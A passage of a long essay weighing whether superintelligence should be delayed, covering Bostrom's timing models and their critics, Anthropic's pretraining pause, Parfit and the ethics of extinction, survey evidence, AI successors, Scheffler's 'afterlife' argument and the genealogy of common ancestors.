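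Delay may be less bad for older people than this suggests. A government that supported a delay could also spend far more on treating the diseases of old age, which would help the people with the most to lose from waiting. No treatment available today would add 1,400 years to a life, but that figure is only a guess about what would happen if everything went well.

Bostrom worries that a delay could become permanent. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait another few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. The timing model itself doesn't lead to a permanent delay, because the risk in it falls every year and the remaining wait gets shorter. One critic misread the model, thinking that someone who ran it again each year would get the same advice to wait.

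### Objections to the models

Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of people who die. One critic concluded that, under the formula, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years is equivalent to taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would find the first option monstrous. The gamble is arguably even worse, because if it fails, there are no survivors to have children and carry on.

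Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and was not meant to show which risks are acceptable. The more elaborate models support more caution. He added that deliberately killing a random part of humanity may be wrong in ways that letting technology advance is not. His point about killing is fair, but the critic's comparison also applies to the later models, where a launch with a 32% risk comes out the same as killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

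Another critic complained that Bostrom claims to take the view of everyone alive but takes that of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. One of his defenders correctly answered that he openly discusses the differences between age groups. The complaint is also wrong about the simple model, in which even a twenty-year-old should accept a 96% risk to gain 1,400 years of life.

But the critic has a good point about timing. Bostrom's model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is roughly the death rate of an American in their early seventies. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The two figures differ because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die until late in life. The model makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are. With the true death rate, a 20% risk that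 falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of roughly ten years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. The correction adds only a few years in the versions with a 3% discount rate and a better life after the launch, because impatience matters more than death rates there. It also doesn't affect the case for pausing late, which depends on when safety work is most productive.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or weaker AI. Bostrom accepts that this could change the answer considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. The wait would expose them to no more risk of death than ten years do now.

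A critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models progress on safety in great detail. In reply, he said that progress against ageing had been slow and that expensive treatments would struggle to reach the whole world. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful and believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If AI can do that while it is still well short of superintelligence, old people have much less reason to hurry. (Some critics also mention cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. It would make waiting much cheaper if it worked, but nobody knows whether it does.)

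The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper more broadly in *Full speed ahead!*. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most people, but he finds the paper reckless. He cares about future generations, and the calculation gives that concern no weight. Bostrom states this limitation, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that politicians may take literally. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people have the preferences built into the models. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the whole idea, even at 1%.

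Bostrom has defended the approach by arguing that ethics is complicated, so it helps to work out one part at a time. Concern for people alive today is part of most people's ethics, but the usefulness of the answer depends on how large a part it is. Häggström is probably right that many people would refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy, though this is only his guess.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks AI developers should likewise have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. That would protect the young from a risk they had not chosen, but it would do less for the old. Most people are young enough to wait, so a majority could choose a delay that many eighty-year-olds would not survive.

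### A real delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei added that no safety incident had prompted the decision. A reader asked whether Anthropic was between training runs anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

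Bostrom finds this kind of pause, in which a leading company uses up some of its lead, relatively attractive because it needs no new laws and ends by itself when competitors catch up. He is warier of government bans and international treaties, which could push development into military or secret projects, or become permanent. But he expects a pause to do the most good between training and full release, and Anthropic's delay came before training.

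The delay also seems to have had little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Eli Lifland, who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

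If the estimate is about right, old people lost almost nothing from the delay. An eighty-year-old has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying in any two or three days. Worldwide, about 430,000 people die in two and a half days. If the risk of extinction is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, two and a half more days of progress on safety would prevent about 1.1 million deaths on average. Anthropic's staff also got six weeks to work on the safety of the next model, so the benefit could be larger, although nobody has measured it.

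Amodei has also proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the effect. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would not be longer because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. An eighty-year-old would have about a 1.7% chance of dying during the extra four months. If the risk from AI were 20%, the delay would be worth it for them if it reduced that risk to about 18.6% or less.

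People who want a much longer delay were unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He previously likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small.

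Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows personally what delay can mean. He still wants AI companies to slow down, though not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. In his September essay, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

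If he is right about that, even very old people should want the extra time. Suppose two years reduced the risk from 20% to 5%. An eighty-year-old has about a 90% chance of living that long, so their overall chance of survival would rise from 80% to about 85%. If the two years reduced the risk only to 16%, their chance of survival would fall from 80% to about 75%.

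## Is the loss of future generations worse than the deaths of everyone alive?

The calculations so far count only people who are alive today. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of the loss, and a good number of them got the idea from the last pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
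3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing everyone would add only about 83 million deaths. Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, and in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he called the difference between the two wars "very much greater".

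His reason was how much time humanity may have left. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 83 million people survived, their descendants could have nearly all of that future, which would be lost if nobody survived. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes explicit that the comparison assumes the survivors eventually rebuild civilization. If they died out after a century, the two wars would be much closer in how bad they are.

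Parfit thought people could reach his conclusion in two ways. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would mourn the happy lives that future people would have lived. Others might mourn the lost progress in science, the arts and making the world more just, and that loss depends much less on how many people there would have been.

Two years earlier, the journalist Jonathan Schell had separated the same losses in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war. He imagined one disaster that kills most people but leaves a few million to repopulate the world, and another in which a chemical sterilizes everybody but does no other harm. Schell argued that counting the dead in a nuclear war measures only the first kind of loss. McMahan (1986) brought future generations into the debate about nuclear deterrence. People were arguing about whether it was better to be "red than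 dead", which he thought was too narrow a question, perhaps above all because it ignored everyone who would come later.

### How many people there might be

The number of lives that extinction would prevent depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the future:

| Assumptions | Lives still to come |
|---|---|
| The average woman has 1.6 children from now on | About 15 billion |
| Ten billion people at a time, living 80 years each, until humanity is a million years old | About 100 trillion |
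| One billion people at a time, living 100 years each, for a billion years | 10¹⁶, or 10,000 trillion |
| People settle around all the stars in our part of the universe | 10²³ every century |
| The same stars power computers that run human minds | 10³⁸ every century |

The million-year figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, a student of Parfit's. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord notes that a typical mammal species lasts about that long and that humanity is about 200,000 years old. If 100 trillion people are still to come, they outnumber the living by about 12,000 to one. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue by Holden Karnofsky, one speaker concludes that anyone who puts today's world first is treating a living person as worth more than 10,000 future people.

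The largest figures are from Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, which dates from 2003. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it has 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. For the computers, he assumed that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷. (The more modest 10¹⁶ is also his, from a later paper.)

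These numbers favor reducing the risk of extinction over reaching the stars sooner. Each century of delay loses 10²³ lives, but that is a tiny fraction of the total because the stars will last for billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His 2026 models recommend delays of months or years because they leave out all these future people.

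The future could also be small, as in the first row of the table, where it holds 15 billion people. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 3.6 billion in a generation of 28 years. If women had 1.6 children on average, roughly the American rate today, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, and future generations would total about 15 billion people. At 80 years each, they would live 1.2 trillion years, less than four times the 330 billion years that people alive today have left. Parfit's conclusion would still hold for anyone who counts every year of life equally, but future lives would no longer vastly outweigh present ones.

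Nobody knows whether birth rates will stay that low for centuries. The larger estimates also assume that humanity would not soon go extinct from another cause after surviving AI. If the extinction risk from all causes were 20% a century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average.

### Does anyone lose by never existing?

On the person-affecting view, the harm to the living is all the harm that extinction does, however many trillions of people might have followed.

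Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly for its whole life, but that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by choosing not to. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson summed up the second judgement by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

The asymmetry is much harder to explain than to believe. A strict person-affecting view doesn't count the happy child's welfare, as the asymmetry requires, but it doesn't count the miserable child's either, because that child too will exist only if its parents conceive it. The view therefore gives no reason against conceiving a child who will suffer, apart from the trouble this would cause other people.

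McMahan, who helped make the asymmetry famous, now rejects the half about happy children. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) sets out McMahan's argument and replies to it. McMahan starts from an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which everyone takes a pill that makes them happier but infertile. In Roberts's version, each living person's welfare rises from 8 to 10, and a much larger number of future people, who would each have had 10, never exist. Anyone who thinks that taking the pill makes things worse can't think so because of its effect on the living, since they all gain. McMahan infers that the people who never get to live must matter for their own sakes. He adds that if a child's future misery is a reason not to conceive it, its future happiness should be a reason to conceive it.

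Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter and that a happy life is a benefit to the person who has it. But she suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss counts because the child exists. The happy child loses out only if it is never conceived, and since it doesn't exist in that outcome, its loss doesn't count. In the same way, she says, our parents had no duty to have us, though they did have a duty to treat us well once they had us.

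This gives the right answers about children, but it is not obvious why existence should determine which losses count once Roberts has agreed that possible people matter. McMahan could say that she has described the asymmetry without explaining it. But her more modest claim seems right that McMahan cannot get from "possible people matter" to "extinction is the worst thing that could happen" without first showing that her distinction is mistaken. She also worries that if extinction is worse than anything else, it might be right to prevent it even when doing so makes life much worse for many people who do exist.

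John Broome pointed out that neutrality about new people also leads to a contradiction. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a welfare of 10, or the same child with a welfare of 5. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, both ways of having the child are exactly as good as having none, so they must be as good as each other. But 10 is clearly better for the child than 5. Roberts avoids the contradiction by saying that adding people is neutral only when no available alternative would be better for them. The drawback is that whether a world with the child at 5 is as good as a world without the child then depends on what else the couple could have done.

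The asymmetry may also imply that extinction would be an improvement. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, and if their misery counts against that future while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, an empty world would seem to be better. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on an earlier paper of his that denies this. He argues that the objection misunderstands neutrality, because a neutral new life need not be worth exactly zero. Calling a happy life neutral can mean that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the world without, nor exactly as good, much as a great novel may be neither better nor worse than a great symphony. A future with billions of happy lives and some wretched ones then need not be worse than an empty world. But it need not be better either, so anyone who wants to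 agree with Parfit about extinction needs another reason.

### The non-identity problem

In his 1983 essay *The Further Future*, Parfit argues against the idea that something can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. He imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

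The policy seems plainly wrong, but it is hard to name anyone it made worse off. A different energy policy changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After two centuries, almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The victims therefore owe their existence to the Risky Policy, and if their lives were worth living before the accident, they can't complain that it made them worse off. This is called the non-identity problem. A careless AI policy that left people in 2200 poorer or less free would raise the same problem.

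In a later talk, Parfit called the claim that such a choice could not make things worse "clearly false." He held that the deaths and injuries are just as bad as they would be if the same people had existed either way. He admitted that not everyone had come to agree, though he had once hoped they would.

If Parfit is right about the Risky Policy, the strict person-affecting view is wrong, and we can't conclude that extinction is harmless to the unborn just because it makes nobody worse off. The example also poses some difficulty for Roberts's view, unless the same victims could have existed and avoided the accident. But it compares two futures that both have people in them. One can believe that future people should be safe and well off, whoever they turn out to be, and still see no reason why there have to be any. The non-identity problem is therefore a better argument for protecting the people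 of 2200 from a bad AI policy than for making sure that there are people in 2200.

### Extinction without early deaths

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She assesses these reasons as a contractualist, which means she holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it, and that each person may object only on their own behalf. Only the pain, death and trauma of living people remain as reasons, because somebody who never exists can't object to anything and the end of civilization isn't an injury to any one person.

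The deaths of everyone alive are enough to make an AI catastrophe wrong, for the same sort of reason that killing a million people is wrong, though on a much larger scale.

Johann Frick, writing in the same year, agrees that nobody has a duty to create happy people for their own sake, but he thinks extinction would be a grave loss because humanity is valuable in itself, like a great work of art or a natural wonder. On his view, we should preserve such things but needn't make as many of them as possible. Someone who loves tigers wants them to survive but needn't want as many as the planet can hold. Frick's reason for preventing extinction is therefore much the same whether 15 billion people are still to come or 10³⁸.

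Frick's argument has the advantage of not depending on guesses about colonizing galaxies, but it makes the value of humanity hard to weigh against other things. It gives no obvious way to work out how many living people's interests one may sacrifice to preserve humanity. Humanity might also count as preserved if a few thousand survivors lived in a reserve run by AI, unless its value lies partly in people running their own affairs.

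In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that never existing can't harm anyone. Beard and Kaczmarek borrow an idea from Parfit's last work, that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than not existing. If so, possible people might have some claim on us, even if it is weaker than that of a living person who needs help.

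The differences between these positions are clearest when an extinction kills nobody early. In one such case, everyone becomes infertile against their will, and in the other, everyone freely decides not to have children:

| View | Unwanted infertility | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal view | A terrible loss of good lives | The same loss |
| McMahan | Terrible for the sake of those who never live | The same |
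| Strict person-affecting view | Bad only for the living, who wanted children and face a hard old age | No worse than having children, if the last generation can look after itself |
| Finneron-Burns | Wrong if someone causes it, because of what the living suffer | Wrongs nobody |
| Frick | Destroys something valuable in itself | Destroys the same thing |

Many people will feel that something is badly wrong in the last column but hesitate to say that anybody has a duty to have a baby. Frick's view probably fits both reactions best. The impersonal view explains the first reaction more simply, but its defenders have to explain why parents may stop at two children when a happy third would make the world better.

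### What people say when researchers ask them

Parfit had guessed that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They changed the 99% war to a catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and everyone dying from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

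Some people saw only this plain comparison. Others saw one of four variations, in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them, the instructions reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, or humanity would go on to a long and wonderful future if it survived. The researchers also tried two of the versions on 71 people who regarded preventing existential catastrophes as the most important cause. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the difference between 80% and 100% is greater:

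| Group | Plain version | Zebras | Sterilization | Long-term reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to preventing extinction | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Parfit had guessed correctly. Even when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, most respondents in both countries thought the difference between 80% and 100% was smaller than the difference between none and 80%. In the American sample, the sterilization result was not quite statistically distinguishable from the result for the plain version.

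Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long term. That is probably part of the explanation, since a short reminder doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. But a reminder can also hint at the answer a researcher wants, and even with it, half of the British group and about 60% of the American group disagreed with him.

The promise of a wonderful future changed far more minds. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present and were close to neutral about whether a new happy person makes the world better. Anyone who holds those two opinions has little reason to agree with Parfit, and it is not a sign that they have failed to think. (People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were somewhat more likely to agree with him, which is mild evidence on the other side.)

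The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently at the start. They were 17% of the British group who saw the plain version and a third of the Oxford students. With them included, only about one in five of the British group agreed with Parfit.

The team that ran the British study found the same result in American and Oxford samples, but nobody else seems to have published a replication. The closest work is a set of studies by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier research. Fewer than one in ten thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human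 progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. So most people care about humanity's future, even if they don't think its loss outweighs billions of deaths.

Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. But when a different group ranked it against seven ordinary problems, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be 30% to be the highest priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

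The researchers lowered that threshold by first asking some people how likely the deaths of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing them became the top priority. These people then set a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% for everyone else, but their actual priorities did not change. All of these answers date from 2022 to 2024, before this year's public warnings from inside AI companies, so opinion may have changed since.

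### Would AI successors fill the gap?

An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all intelligent life on Earth would leave nobody to have a future. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this difference undermines the usual case for delaying AI among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

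That case borrows the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait. Barnett replies that AIs might settle the galaxy themselves. If they had experiences or preferences that mattered, the future would be full of valuable lives, though not human ones. Utilitarians are supposed to care about welfare wherever it occurs, so Barnett thinks that people who still regard everything as lost are attached to the human species for its own sake. He compares this change to the way each generation dies and another takes over, and doubts that replacement by AIs would obviously be much worse.

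Barnett agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. But if we set aside the far future, only the trade-off for living people that Bostrom models is left, and Barnett thinks this trade-off favours developing AI quickly unless the risk is high.

He also doubts that people care very much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens arrive. In the other, everyone gets two years of hell, then dies painfully, and a new population of humans follows. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but the utopia is so much better for the people choosing that their choice reveals little about how much the species matters to them. Barnett also points out that people spend most of their money on themselves and their children and save very little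 for distant generations. A critic answered that nobody expects their savings to affect whether humanity survives. The critic thought people would vote against accepting a much higher risk of extinction in return for a few more years of life.

Other critics doubt that an AI civilization would be worth much. AIs may have no conscious experience, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. Barnett expects commercial pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, but it is an open question whether preferences matter morally without feelings. Even conscious AIs might not value friendship, beauty or fairness. Human parents can expect their children to share most of their values because the two share genes and a culture, and critics see no comparable link between humans and AIs.

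Barnett answers that AIs will not have random values, because companies train them on human writing. That is a fair point about AIs in general, but the AIs in question have killed or permanently overpowered eight billion people, which suggests that their training went wrong.

His best point is that people who appeal to the huge number of possible future lives need to show that a future of AIs would be worth less than a future of humans, which they seldom try to do. The largest estimates include minds that run on computers. Anyone who relies on the figure of 10³⁸ has therefore accepted that a digital mind can matter as much as a human one, and can't dismiss AI successors merely for being machines.

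Barnett would suspend judgement about which civilization would be better, but with numbers this large, even a small difference is enough to settle the matter. If an AI civilization were 99% as valuable as a human one with 10¹⁶ lives, the missing 1% would be equivalent to 100 trillion lives, 12,000 times the number of people now alive, and the argument for delay would be as strong as ever. If the AI civilization were 1% better, the same arithmetic would favour letting it replace us. Since the conclusion depends on a difference nobody can measure, the argument is a weak guide to policy in either direction.

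Even so, on the impersonal view, the uncertainty favours waiting. If people stay in control and later learn that AIs have rich and happy lives, they can still make room for them, whereas nobody could undo human extinction if the AIs that caused it turned out to feel nothing. On Bostrom's figures, a utilitarian loses almost nothing by taking a few centuries to find out.

On Frick's view, it matters whether AIs could carry humanity on. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers don't agree on what the word means. If humanity is a biological species, it ends with the last human being, whatever AIs do. But if it is a tradition of science, art and argument, machines that understood and cared about that tradition might continue it. On the strict person-affecting view, this makes no difference, because AIs that do not yet exist count for no more than children who do not yet exist,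 and the loss is still the lives of the people already here.

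## Do people have a stake of their own in descendants they will never meet?

Suppose a woman who is now 80 dies peacefully at 89, and an AI catastrophe kills everyone else a month later. The catastrophe takes no years from her life, so measured by life expectancy she loses nothing. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that she could still lose a great deal. Scheffler, who doesn't believe that people survive their own deaths, uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one dies.

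He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most people would be horrified, above all for the people they love. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would try to work out whether the end of all love and music outweighs the end of all torture.

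Scheffler also thinks much of what people do would start to seem pointless while they were still alive. A cancer researcher might give up, because a cure could be decades away and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. People would be less keen to have children, reform institutions or put up buildings. But cancer researchers already know they may die before anyone finds a cure, and this doesn't stop them. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

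### The infertile world

The asteroid kills the audience's families and friends, and grief for them might explain the whole reaction, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end with the people already alive. James imagines a world of apathy and despair, where even sex has lost its appeal. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture.

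Everyone alive today will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. If everyone became infertile, no additional people would die. The only difference would be that people whom nobody has met would never exist, and we would still regard that as a catastrophe.

Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel any better than the people in the novel, most of whom grew up expecting humanity to continue. This suggests that the despair is not only shock. He also doesn't think the despair is only a selfish worry about having nobody to look after them when they are old, because he finds it unbelievable that robot carers would make them content.

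Some things would keep their value in the infertile world. People would still want relief from severe pain, and probably friends too. Trivial goals, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, would matter as little as they do now.

The woman of 80 dies without knowing what is coming, so she never feels this despair. But Scheffler thinks we also believe that the value of our work depends on whether humanity actually survives. A drug that made people in the infertile world believe in the future would cheer them up without making their cancer research more useful. If the woman spent her career developing a vaccine for children, and all the children die a month after her funeral, her work achieved less than she had hoped. Scheffler is surer about this kind of work than about history or philosophy, which may be worth doing even if nobody is left to read them.

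Both thought experiments make the end of humanity certain, whereas an AI catastrophe is only a risk. A 10% chance that nobody will be around to use a cure reduces its expected benefit by about a tenth, and most researchers would presumably keep working on it. Scheffler's prediction of despair therefore has little bearing on AI risk at the levels most experts estimate. His claim about the value of people's work still applies, but the loss of value is proportional to the risk.

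### Would people get over it?

The lectures came out in 2013 as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from other philosophers. According to a review of the book, Susan Wolf agrees that news of humanity's end would be deeply unsettling, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, learn about the world and help one another.

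Scheffler and Wolf also disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were coming soon after his lifetime. Wolf thinks there would still be plenty of time for the homework to be useful.

Wolf seems right about much of an ordinary life. A nurse who eased someone's pain in 1985 still did a good thing, whatever happens in 2050. Wolf has less to offer people whose work was meant for later generations, and Scheffler's argument is strongest for them.

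Harry Frankfurt points out that people value many things for their own sake and could go on doing so. He also questions whether wanting humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since natural selection may have given us that desire. Scheffler had already said in the lectures that explaining parental love by evolution doesn't show that it isn't love. But he largely accepts the point about altruism, because he thinks people depend on later generations more than they realize, which is different from being generous to them.

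In Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares the view in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each round of investors with the next round's money. If each generation's work gets its value from the generation after it, the last generation's work is worth little, which reduces the value of the work before it, and so on back to ours. Scheffler says people need humanity to last a long time after them, but not forever. He isn't sure there is a reason for this, and suspects that people can't grasp billions of years. The problem is less serious if later generations add to the value of what we do but are not its only source.

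Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that Scheffler's comparison is a fallacy. Someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water could lose the apples without disaster because the oranges would remain, but then losing the oranges too would be fatal. This doesn't show that oranges matter more than apples, because if the oranges were lost first, the apples would seem to matter more. Similarly, people already know that they will die, so the infertile world takes away the only thing they have left. Hiller suspects that many people, if they had to choose, would give up later generations to live indefinitely themselves.

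That choice is not far-fetched if superintelligence might let people live for 1,400 years. Niko Kolodny, who edited Scheffler's book, suggested a version close to the position of an old person who hopes for AI soon, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives long after you, or live to an old age and humanity perishes when you do. Scheffler had said that he would rather die sooner than live on as the last person on Earth. A fear of loneliness could explain that preference, but not the same choice in Kolodny's version.

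Hiller wants philosophers and social scientists to study such questions together, and he admits that his own answers are armchair guesses. His objection defeats the claim that later generations matter more to us than our own lives, but it doesn't show that later generations matter little to us. He also mentions the psychologist Erik Erikson's theory that people often become more concerned about later generations as they age, partly because they want to leave something behind.

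### Reasons besides duty

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), where he gives four reasons to care about them:

- **Interest:** much of what we do is worth more if people live on after us.
- **Love:** many people love humanity and would hate to see it destroyed.
- **Valuation:** things we value, such as singing, jokes and family celebrations, would disappear too.
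- **Reciprocity:** later generations depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for part of the value of our lives.

In a review of the book, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether the first reason is more than self-interest. If it isn't, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give it much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. If it is, she thinks it amounts to the ordinary moral view that future people matter. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading, saying that we have an interest in future generations partly because they already matter to us.

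Greaves is right that feeling better about one's own career would be a poor main reason to prevent extinction. But it does answer the narrower question of whether an old person has anything to lose. She also doubts that our lives are better because later generations will exist, and suggests that it may be healthier to appreciate what is good here and now. An eighty-year-old who has learned to do that has less at stake on Scheffler's account.

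### What happens to a family line

Most people who talk about the future of humanity are probably thinking of their own children and grandchildren. If everyone in a family has two children and no relatives marry each other, the line grows like this:

| Generations from now | Descendants in that generation | Average share of their DNA from the original ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
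| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | About 1 million | One millionth |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | Less than one letter of DNA |

If each person had 1.6 children, there would be only about 110 descendants in the tenth generation. In either case, each of them would inherit on average about a thousandth of their DNA from the original ancestor, but actual shares vary because people inherit DNA in large blocks. The geneticist Graham Coop explains in *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013) that with each generation, a descendant is more likely to have inherited no block at all. In an example from his *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), the most recent ancestor who contributed no DNA is only seven generations back.

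The last row of the table is impossible in practice, because it would give one person more descendants than there are people alive today. Long before then, distant cousins would have had children together, merging the branches. In *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals* (1999), the statistician Joseph Chang showed that if people choose partners at random, the most recent common ancestor of everyone in a population of N people lived about log₂ N generations ago. That is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach N. For eight billion people it is 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

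Everyone who lived 1.77 times as far back as the most recent common ancestor, and who still has living descendants, is an ancestor of the whole population. For eight billion people, that is about 58 generations, or 1,750 years, ago. Coop's *Our vast, shared family tree* (2017) adds that roughly 80% of a generation end up as ancestors of everyone. The rest have no children, or their lines die out.

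People tend to have children with someone who lives nearby and speaks their language. *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) allows for this by dividing the world into regions with a little migration between them. According to the anthropologist John Hawks in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the most recent common ancestor in their most detailed model lived about 3,400 years ago. He thinks their migration figures are probably too low. A few thousand years before that ancestor, according to Olson's *Research on Ancestry*, everyone was an ancestor of either all the people alive today or none of them.

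If populations keep mixing, an eighty-year-old with grandchildren will probably be an ancestor of every human being alive a few thousand years from now, or perhaps sooner, since people travel much more than they used to. Caring about her descendants at that point would mean caring about all of humanity.

But she could also conclude the opposite. If she cares about her descendants because they take after her, she has little reason to care about people who have inherited almost nothing from her, and the mathematics can't prove her wrong.

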